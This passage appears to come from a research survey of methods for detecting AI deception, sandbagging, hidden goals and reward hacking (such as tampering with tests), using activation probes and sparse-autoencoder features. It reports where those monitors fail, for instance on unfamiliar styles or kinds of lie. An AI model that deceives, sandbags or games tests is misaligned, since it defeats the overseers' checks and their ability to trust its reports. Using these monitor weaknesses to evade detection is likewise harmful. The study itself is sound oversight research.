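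Lbath and Amini tried to supply some of that missing context. Before the model read a function, their system gave it a description of the project's likely threats, warnings from a conventional code scanner and information about related functions. A small nonlinear probe then read the activations. On PrimeVul, a collection of paired vulnerable and fixed C and C++ functions, the best single-model version was 60.0% accurate. The same models were 7.4 to 8.7 points less accurate when asked directly for a verdict on the same prompt, so the activations held information missing from the answers. The probe labelled both versions correctly in only 22.3% of pairs, reversed the labels in 2.3%, and gave both versions the same label in the remaining three quarters.

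On this collection, validation accuracy was 1.9 points lower with the function alone than with the added context, a difference within the margin of error. A system that reasoned over several steps with the same model reached 59.2% on the same test, but took about six minutes per function, compared with about one second for the probe. Lbath and Amini plan to use the probe for a first screening and pass only high-risk functions to an agent that can try to prove the flaw is real.

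## How well do directions for deception, cheating and everyday concepts hold up?

The text alone often doesn't show whether a function is vulnerable or a sentence is a lie. For example, "I have no hidden goal" is a lie if it comes from a model that has one and true otherwise, so a detector needs other information, such as the model's activations, to tell which it is. Cheating on a programming task usually leaves traces in the code, and a concept like ambition is often clear from a single sentence. If directions work better for concepts the more clearly the text shows them, they should do worst on deception and best on ambition.

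### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Much of the work on deception builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Their probe learns from pairs of instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, use this version of the recipe:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
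2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Collect the activations on the reply, leaving out its last five tokens so that they don't reveal whether the statement is true.
4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came before the reply.

The two replies are identical, so the probe can learn only from the effect of the instruction. Researchers hope the resulting direction also responds when a model deceives someone for other reasons.

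The first results were encouraging. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Apollo's probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation (*sandbagging*). In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) reproduced another of the results, on role-playing scenarios, using Llama-3.3-70B. They measured an AUROC of 0.963 and a recall of 0.867 at a 1% false-positive rate. However, they set that rate on 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, so it doesn't cover honest replies in a role-play, which are much more similar to the deceptive ones.

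Natarajan and colleagues then tried the standard recipe on Gemma-2-9B with ten collections of deceptive and honest replies, and got an average AUROC of 0.689. The table shows five of the collections. For the last column, they replaced the general instruction to deceive with one for a specific kind of deception, such as concealment. They picked the best of 16 kinds for each collection after seeing the results.

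| Collection | Standard probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (the model must persuade the user of something false about itself) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lying about known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The sandbagging result is close to chance, although Apollo's probe had done well on the same kind of deception. The models differ in size and family, and Gemma generated its own replies for the new test, so the method may work only with certain models or examples.

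On known facts, the probe more than half the time scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies. In one case that suggests why, the model was told to play a spokesperson for the aircraft maker Boeing and protect the company's reputation. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about a software fault before two fatal crashes, and the probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond when a reply departs from the assigned role, which here required lying. The probe also flagged a lot of harmless fiction.

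They nevertheless conclude that such probes detect the *intent* to deceive. Their main evidence is that, across 2,000 probes with different settings, the wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5%. This gap is partly a result of the design, because both halves of a pair contain the same statement and the probe can learn little from it. A direction that detected only an instruction to deceive would show the same pattern.

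It is also doubtful that the specific probes detect the kinds of deception they are named for. On artificial test sets for each of the 16 kinds, the probe named for that kind beat the standard probe on 12 sets but was among the three best probes on only eight. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had an average correlation of 0.85, so these six probes mostly detect the same thing.

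### Near-perfect scores in one style of writing

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tried to find out why deception probes fail, using four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main dataset, a model answers factual questions after being told either to be honest or to give false answers. Probes on all four models had an AUROC of at least 0.998.

Kumar then changed the style of the text, for example to Shakespearean or sarcastic language. The table gives average AUROCs for the two models on which Kumar also tried a remedy:

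| Training data | Test data | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | Neutral style | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Neutral style | Eight other styles | 0.759 | 0.485 |
| Neutral style and four others | The remaining four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

When trained only on neutral examples, the probe for the larger model did no better than guessing in other styles. Adding four styles to the training data almost solved the problem, even for styles that were still left out. The activations evidently contained a signal that worked across styles, but training on neutral examples alone did not favor it over signals that failed in other styles.

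Kumar also tested four hypotheses about how the models represent deception:

- **A single direction.** Kumar rejects this, because probes trained on one kind of deception did not transfer well to others. Retraining at the layer that suited the new kind did not help.
- **A subspace**, meaning a small set of directions that together carry the signal. Within each dataset, Kumar found no statistically significant subspace. Yet classifiers that used the five or more directions of greatest variation recovered most of the signal, so Kumar describes deception as spread over many weak features.
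- **A cone**, meaning all mixtures of several directions in non-negative amounts. Kumar's abstract gives no verdict on this one.
- **Entropy**, or the model's uncertainty about its next word. If lying made a model less certain, a probe might measure only that. Kumar rejects this too. The correlation between probe scores and entropy never exceeded 0.454, and removing the part of the signal that entropy could predict lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

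Kumar's logistic-regression probes each use a single direction, and they separated lies from truths with an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the same dataset, AUROC fell to between 0.61 and 0.80 when Kumar kept only the direction along which the activations varied most. But that direction need not be the one that best separates lies from truths. The failed transfer between kinds of deception is much better evidence than this drop that no single direction works for all of them.

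In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive in this dataset, the model was told to lie but answered correctly. This made no difference to the AUROC, so the direction seems to detect the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than false statements.

### One kind of lie to another

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other situations. Its AUROC was 0.874 when a model was asked to confirm or deny insider trading, 0.706 for written reports that might conceal the trading, and 0.606 for sandbagging. Probes trained on the new situations reached 0.869 to 0.950, even though they could use only the 100 directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Those directions therefore contained information about deception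 in the new situations, but the original probe relied on other directions.

Probes can do worse than guessing on kinds of lie they weren't trained on. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They tested the probes on four other kinds of lie, at a shallow layer (20% of the way through the network) and a deeper one (66%). The last column gives the result of a reference probe trained on half of the same test collection. This probe read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so its result is only a rough ceiling.

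| Lie | AUROC, shallow layer | AUROC, deeper layer | Recall, deeper layer | Reference AUROC, deeper layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

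The third row shows why recall can mislead when reported alone. A recall of 0.76 looks respectable. But every lie above the threshold outscores every truthful answer below it, so

AUROC ≥ recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

An AUROC of 0.31 implies a false-positive rate of at least 1 − 0.31/0.76, or about 59%, so the probe also flagged most of the truthful answers.

In the last row, the probe almost always scored the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents denials of dangerous knowledge and simple fabrications in opposite ways. A more ordinary explanation may be that the direction partly tracks harmful content. In this dataset, the lies are cautious denials and the honest answers admit to knowing something dangerous, so such a direction would give the honest answers higher scores. Moustafa and colleagues did not test this explanation.

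In its *Aletheia Retrospective*, the research group EleutherAI reports that each of the five linear probes it tested gave significantly reversed rankings on at least one new dataset. To correct a reversal, a user would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

Transfer to another language seems much easier. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained only on English lies separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. This is consistent with the failures above, because a translation changes nearly every word but can leave the kind of lie the same. The result also makes it unlikely that the probe simply relies on English vocabulary.

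### Does the model believe the opposite?

Testing a lie detector requires cases where the model believes one thing and says another. Researchers often create these cases with *model organisms*, models trained to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal that they deny. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that many existing model organisms may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about, so a probe that detects no lie in such a model might be right. The researchers, at the UK AI Security Institute, built 13 new organisms that state their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning, and also tested 31 ordinary models instructed to lie.

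On instructed lies, all four detectors, two of which were activation probes, improved as the models became more capable. The results were very different for models trained to lie, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that existing detectors can't support confident claims about whether a model is lying.

A later study, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It separates falsehoods that the preceding text exposes from falsehoods that only someone with knowledge of the model's beliefs could recognise. For example, the transcript is enough to expose a model that tells the user a test passed after a tool reported that it failed, but not a model that denies a hidden goal. The researchers, at the safety organisation FAR.AI, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, almost entirely of the first kind, and tested whether the probes would also detect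 the second.

The method adds a question to the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and inserts the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn. The detector's score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers, so anything in the conversation that raises both equally cancels out.

In the hardest test, the researchers questioned eight model organisms about goals they had and goals they didn't have. The denials looked alike, but only some were lies. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that concealed a user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics. These figures come from a small transformer that reads many tokens and layers, so they are not evidence about single directions. Simply comparing the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No" worked just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against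 0.908 for the transformer.

Linear probes did well on some of the other tests. They had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at recognising Chinese models' false answers to politically sensitive questions, except on the smallest model. But more elaborate probes consistently beat the linear ones in a test where a hint led the model to change an answer it had given ten times out of ten without the hint. They also did better on the largest model, Kimi K3, at detecting an agent secretly working on something the user had not asked for. The best of them scored 0.98 on that task, and the linear probes scored 0.89.

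One organism shows how hard it is to interpret a miss. Its system prompt described the user as either a business customer or a free user. With business customers, it recommended a particular cloud provider and denied having been trained to do so, and the transformer probe detected these denials with an AUROC of 0.997. With free users, it behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of its denials that it had the goal, at a 2% false-positive rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when talking to a free user. That may be right, but without independent evidence of the belief, any missed lie could be excused this way. They have somewhat better evidence for the mathematics organism. Once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC for its denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

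### Cheating on programming tasks

A language model rewarded for passing tests may learn to edit the tests instead of fixing its program, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Labels for reward hacking are easier to check than labels for deception, because the edited files remain after the model has finished.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B. The model could edit the tests in one setting and only its solution in the other. GPT-5.4 examined the final files from 136,900 attempts and marked those that tampered with the tests, wrote the expected answers directly into the program or otherwise avoided the task. Simple rules labelled the rest as not cheating. A human reviewer, helped by a language model, agreed with the labels in 97% of 305 cases.

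The best activation detector computes a weighted sum of the activations from two layers at each token and averages the eight highest sums. Jiang and colleagues compared its scores only between attempts at the same problem, so it could not succeed by identifying problems that make cheating more likely. Its AUROC was 0.987 on problems absent from the training data.

This doesn't mean that the detector needed access to the model's intentions. An ordinary classifier with 22 visible features of the final files scored 0.985:

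| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Visible features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Word frequencies | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| Several activation detectors plus visible features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

When the model could edit the tests, nearly all cheating involved editing them, which a program can detect by comparing files. Activations helped more with read-only tests, where the cheating was in the solution itself.

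The choice of label mattered more than the choice of detector. Some attempts to cheat fail because another test still exposes the fault. Jiang and colleagues trained one detector to recognise all attempts and another to recognise only those that fooled the visible tests. On problems with editable tests, the first detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.981 and the second with an AUROC of 0.650. A simpler linear detector trained on successful cheating scored 0.303, which means it usually ranked attempts below honest work, so calling its direction "cheating" would be misleading. The failed attempts had been among the negative examples during training.

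How well the detectors transferred depended on which type of cheating was missing from the training data. When the researchers left out examples of one type of cheating inside the solution, the detectors still recognised it with an AUROC of about 0.99. When they left out tampering with tests, the AUROC fell to between 0.76 and 0.82. Detectors with similar scores on the original problems could also perform very differently on another collection of programming problems. The best detector dropped to 0.634 there, while one with almost the same original score (0.982) kept an AUROC of 0.917.

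The prompts in this study also allowed cheating, and one included an instruction to pass the tests by any means necessary. Without such permission, the model cheated in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The combined detector caught 99% of cheating and wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts. If all three rates held in normal use, slightly more than half of its alarms would be false, because the honest attempts it flagged would outnumber the cheating it caught.

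Labelling training activations by which version of a model produced them avoids the need to judge each attempt, but it can confuse reward hacking with other differences between the versions. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned each of three models twice, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking. They converted the activations into SAE features and trained linear classifiers to tell the two versions apart. They then applied the classifiers to versions fine-tuned on a mixture of both kinds of data and compared the results with GPT-4o's judgement of each answer. The F1 scores ranged from 0.760 to 0.946.

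With labels like these, a classifier can succeed by recognising which model wrote an answer, regardless of what the answer contains. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) reports a severe case in detectors that use the text of answers to identify sandbagging. Their recall was 89% when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but 2% when they came from the same one. Wilhelm and colleagues partly guard against this problem by checking their results against GPT-4o. But all their mixed versions were trained on some reward-hacking data, so a signal for that training could still raise the scores of honest answers.

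### Ambition, investigation, democracy and envy

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, chose four concepts that appear in everyday writing and tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They wanted examples that differed only in whether the concept was present, so they built contrast pairs:

1. Take one to three consecutive sentences from an old book to serve as a template.
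2. Have GPT-4o write a new passage with the same sentence structure and the concept present.
3. Have it write another from the same template with the concept absent.
4. Label both passages with a separate prompt, which the researchers had refined until it agreed with people on more than 90% of at least 360 examples.
5. Keep the pair only if the two labels differ.

In one template, a Miss Anstice says she wants some girls to understand something. In the version with ambition, Jake announces, "I aim to reach a million followers this year". In the version without it, Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. Each of the four datasets contains between 8,296 and 15,350 passages.

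On Llama-3-8B, a linear probe for ambition that used only the final token was 81% accurate at the first layer, 91% at the 15th and 92% at the last. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the training labels.

However, a probe on a much simpler representation was nearly as accurate, at 87%. Before its first layer, a language model looks up a list of numbers for each token, regardless of the surrounding words. The probe used the average of these lists, which contains no information about word order. The pairs match in sentence structure but not in vocabulary, and words such as "aim" and "reach" are probably more common when ambition is present. Much of the probes' accuracy could therefore come from individual words.

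The researchers' second test is harder to pass by counting words. They generated 50 stories for each concept. Each story had three ten-sentence paragraphs joined by two linking sentences, and the concept appeared only in the linking sentences. They applied the probe to the activation at every word, and that activation can depend on all the preceding text. Averaged over the 50 stories, the probe's output for ambition rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell below 0.5 again afterwards.

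When Abdelwahab and colleagues instead averaged the activations of all the words so far, the rise and fall disappeared, because by the second linking sentence about 20 sentences that didn't involve ambition had diluted the average. The comparison supports the claim that the activation at the latest word reflects recent text. The researchers go further and take it as evidence that the model does more than collect words, but a count over only the last ten words might also rise and fall with the concept.

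The curve also combines 50 stories, so it doesn't show what share of the linking sentences the probe caught or how often it fired on other sentences. The linking sentences differed from the rest in more than the concept, because each one also had to move the story to a new paragraph. Running the ambition probe on the stories about envy would show whether it responds to any such transition.

### Does it help when the concept is visible in the text?

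Probes seem to detect deception better when the text shows evidence of it. *AgentDecept* (2026) applied a linear probe to GLM-4.7-Flash's activations while that model processed transcripts of Gemini working as an agent, so the probe could use only what the transcripts revealed. The AUROC was 0.979 for falsification, such as inventing a result. When the target also included concealment and evasive answers, which depend more on what the agent leaves out, the AUROC fell to 0.943 and recall at a 2% false-positive rate fell from 56.8% to 35.9%. The probe was still not a sensitive monitor, even for falsification alone, because its recall was only 18.9% at a 1% false-positive rate.

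But how visible a behavior is in the text doesn't predict how well probes detect it in new kinds of examples. Tampering with tests is about the most visible form of cheating, yet detectors trained without examples of it ranked it poorly. Denials of a hidden goal are invisible in the text, yet Hollinsworth and colleagues' more elaborate probes detected most of them. The variety of the training examples seems to predict performance better. Kumar's probes regained performance on unfamiliar styles after training on four others, and Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes for agents were still improving at about 153,000 training examples.

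Varied training data helps only if it varies in the right way, though. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, separately and together, and the mixture was not the best choice for any of their four test collections. Abdelwahab and colleagues' experiments on everyday concepts don't yet allow this comparison, because GPT-4o wrote all their training and test passages with the same prompts. They acknowledge that accuracy on such passages may overstate how well the probes would do on writing from other sources.

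## Do features found without labels fire on what their descriptions name?

Most detectors in the last three sections began with labelled examples, and many failed because those examples were too uniform. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this problem because it is a second network that learns its directions from unlabelled text. *Neurons*, the individual numbers that a network computes inside its layers, don't require a second network. SAE features and neurons are both named afterwards, with a description of the texts on which they fire. Even if the description fits all of those texts, the feature or neuron may not fire on many others that fit equally well, which would make it a poor detector of what it is named for.

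### How features get their names

To describe a feature, researchers usually run a large collection of text through the model and record the feature's value at every token. A person or a language model then reads the excerpts with the highest values and writes a short description. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, one feature from Google's Gemma-2b-IT model has the description "words related to safety and security", written by GPT-3.5. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained a small model to write descriptions and used it to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automatic measures.

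*Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses two common kinds of automatic test to evaluate feature descriptions. In a *discrimination test*, a language model reads the description and a mix of random excerpts and excerpts on which the feature fires, then judges which excerpts fit the description. In a *generation test*, a language model writes texts from the description, and the researchers check whether the feature's values are higher on these than on random texts.

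The discrimination test can hardly detect missed examples, because random texts rarely contain an uncommon concept. Suppose a feature described as "harmful requests" fires only on harmful requests, but on just one in ten of them. Every excerpt on which it fires fits the description, and nearly all the random texts don't. The description therefore gets an almost perfect score, even though the feature's recall is only 10%.

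A generation test would reveal this problem, because most of the new harmful requests would not make the feature fire, but it can't show the cause. The description may be too broad, as when a feature for watermelons is named "fruit", and a narrower description would fix that. Or the feature may fire on an arbitrary subset of harmful requests, in which case no short description will be accurate.

### Measuring recall without a description

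Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated the two causes by leaving out the description. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts on which it fires, mostly those on which it fires most strongly. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar texts. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts on which it fires. In early trials, they also put the automatic description in the prompt, but the feature was then less likely to fire on the new texts. They think some of the descriptions were too general or imprecise.

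They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But among 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. So a feature can look easy to understand and still miss most texts of the kind it seems to detect.

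The failures do not seem to come from flaws in the new texts. In a blind test, people compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with excerpts that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the excerpts, versus 83% of real excerpts that had also activated the feature.

These results cover only 2,061 of the 10,000 SAE features that Tian and colleagues sampled, because they excluded rare features and those that often stopped firing when an excerpt was shortened. They note that these exclusions may favour simpler features. The test also measures recall only on texts that resemble the feature's own excerpts. If a feature fires on harmful requests about weapons but not on those about fraud, all the new texts will be about weapons, and its sensitivity could be 100% even though "harmful requests" would be a bad name for it.

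Across seven SAE designs, average sensitivity fell as the number of features grew. One known cause of missed examples also becomes more common in larger SAEs.

### The S-word feature that misses "short"

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied a concept with indisputable labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. They then trained a linear probe for each letter and searched the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, for the feature closest to each probe.

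At layer 3, feature 6510 of one SAE appears to detect words starting with S. It fires on most S-words and has an F1 score of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires instead.

Feature 1085 also carries the information about the first letter. The vector it adds to the reconstruction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But feature 1085's value is about five times as large, so it contributes about as much of that direction as the main feature usually does. Setting feature 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other feature to zero. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its vector, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant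 effect.

Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. A general feature does not fire on some examples of its concept, and a more specific feature supplies the general concept's direction in those cases. Someone who reads the top-scoring excerpts for feature 6510 will see only words that start with S and has no reason to suspect that the feature does not fire on "short".

Absorption differs from *feature splitting*, in which several narrower features each cover part of a general concept. In one SAE, for example, one feature fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". The descriptions of these features make the division fairly clear, and a detector can combine the two. With absorption, the general feature still appears to cover the whole concept, even though it fails to fire on some instances.

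### Why training rewards the gap

Each SAE feature has an *encoder* vector, which determines the feature's value, and a *decoder* vector, which is multiplied by that value. Training in the standard design minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of all the feature values. The penalty is meant to keep most values at zero, but it also causes absorption.

Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and r the direction for "is the word *short*". Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The activation for "sun" is then u, ignoring everything else about the word, and the activation for "short" is u + r. An SAE can represent these two words in at least two ways:

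| Solution | Encoder vectors | Decoder vectors | Values for "sun" | Values for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | u and r | u and r | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorption | u − r and r | u and r + u | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

Under absorption, the first feature's value for "short" is (u − r) · (u + r) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the "starts with S" feature does not fire. The second feature has a value of 1 and adds the correct activation, r + u. Both solutions reconstruct both words perfectly, but the values for "short" sum to 2 with separate features and 1 with absorption, so absorption gives a lower training loss.

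Chanin and colleagues prove this for any degree of absorption δ between 0 and 1, with encoder vectors u − δr and r and decoder vectors u and r + δu. If P is the share of inputs with both concepts and Q the share with only the general one, the average penalty is

P(2 − δ) + Q

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the penalty falls steadily as δ rises to 1. They also trained an SAE on artificial data in which the general concept was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%. The SAE learned a clean feature for each concept when the two occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed solution when the specific concept occurred only alongside the general one. In that second case, P = 0.05 and Q = 0.20, so by the formula full absorption reduces the average penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

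The saving, δP, grows with the frequency of the specific concept. A general feature may therefore fail to fire on common, typical examples as well as obscure ones. If a feature for malicious requests behaved like the one for S-words, it might fail to fire on phishing emails, because they are common enough to have a feature of their own.

The "starts with S" direction is still intact in this example. The first decoder vector is u, and its dot product with the activation is 1 for both "short" and "sun". A detector that scored activations with this vector would catch both words, while one that used the feature's value would miss "short". This is one reason a linear probe can succeed on the same activations.

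Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues ran a version of the simulation in which the specific concept occasionally occurred without the general one. The general feature then had a value of 1.00 when only the general concept was present and 0.67 when both were. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would miss every case with both concepts, even though the feature is active in them.

### How common absorption is

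To measure absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that a letter's probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fired. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and its vector pointed at least slightly in the letter's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases in which several features absorb the letter together.

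Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features, and in sparser SAEs, which use fewer features per token. Making an SAE less sparse does not solve the problem, because letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in the sparser SAEs, and the reverse in the less sparse ones. The letter features did not match the linear probes at any setting.

Absorption does not explain all the missed words. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) repeated the letter test and also found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs. But in some of the sparsest SAEs, the main features for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other feature had absorbed the rest. These SAEs apparently had features that fired on some of the letter's words but none for the letter itself.

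Most of this evidence comes from spelling, where researchers know every label is correct. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts and counts partial absorption. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption could make features unreliable for detecting bias or deceptive behaviour, but they did not test such features. Absorption requires only that one concept imply another, which is true of most categories of harm.

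### Names that change with the dataset

A description also depends on which texts its author searched. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reported this before SAEs were in use. The researchers looked at the sentences that produced the highest values in individual neurons of the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences often seemed to share one simple concept, but the concept changed when the sentences came from a different dataset. The researchers called this an *interpretability illusion* because the neuron was encoding something much more complex.

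Suppose a direction responds to a mixture of formal tone, numbers and references to the past. In a collection of news articles, the top texts might all be about election results, and in an encyclopedia they might all be about battles. A description based on either set of top texts would be accurate for that collection. The paper distinguishes *dataset-level* concept directions, which track a concept within one dataset, from *global* ones, which track it everywhere. The top texts from a single dataset can't show which kind a direction is.

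In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with an SAE feature for Gemma-2-9B. Its automatic description was about mentions of living rooms, and the feature identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature's value was higher for the English phrase than for any of its translations into 15 languages, and the feature did not fire on the French translation at all. "The English phrase *living room*" would have been a better description, but someone reading only English excerpts would have no reason to specify the language.

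Which features an SAE learns also depends on chance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in groups of three on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values within each group. They called a feature stable if both of the other SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. With 64 active features per token, 64% of features were stable, but with 256, only 3% were. Part of the drop arose because most features in the SAEs with 256 hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the remaining features were stable. One SAE may therefore have a good feature for a concept when another SAE of the same model does not.

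### SAE features against ordinary probes

Several features combined might detect a concept well even if each one misses some examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines and recognising whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they selected the features whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on those features' values. For comparison, they trained five kinds of ordinary classifier directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

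They tested whether adding SAE probes to the ordinary methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first with SAE probes available and then without, and compared the results on new test data. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. They then reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, or mislabeled some training examples, because they expected meaningful features to help most in these conditions. SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of them.

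They also trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on altered versions of eight tasks, with changes such as translating sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. Removing features that seemed irrelevant to the task helped slightly on two of the three tasks they examined, but the remaining features, including the "living room" feature, still transferred badly.

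Some descriptions were wrong. One feature recognised Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Other features did well for reasons unrelated to the task. A feature that mainly fires on full stops and other punctuation separated AI-written from human-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop. Logistic regression had learned the same shortcut, so the SAE wasn't needed to find it.

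One result was more favourable to SAE features. A feature that seems to fire on ungrammatical sentences had an AUROC of 0.76 on a well-known collection of sentences labelled for grammar. Many of its apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical. To estimate how common such mistakes were, the researchers used three language models to classify 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the original label for a quarter of them. The feature was about as accurate as logistic regression on the whole collection, but considerably more accurate on the mislabelled sentences. This is likely because the feature's direction came from unlabelled text, whereas the logistic regression was trained on labels that included the mistakes.

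Earlier work had been more positive. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that SAE features had advantages over raw activations in a few scenarios for detecting text about biological weapons, although they described raw activations as a strong baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues think the choice of baseline may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's classifiers used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while most ordinary probes read only the last token. They tried several combinations on 60 of their tasks:

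| SAE probes read | Ordinary probes read | Share of tasks on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest value over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either of these | Last token, or a learned weighting of all tokens | 8.7% |

Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from reading more of the text. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts this result but cautions against using it to explain every disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE features beat ordinary probes on safety-related data. Those probes read only the last token, but the study also differed in how it selected features and trained the classifier.

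Human labels may not match the concepts a model uses, so a good feature could look like a bad detector. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from thousands of known features. Logistic regression probes trained on the correct labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. SAEs therefore recover features imperfectly even when the true features are known exactly. The comparison favours the probes in one respect, since each was trained on labels for the feature it had to detect.

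### Are single neurons easier to name?

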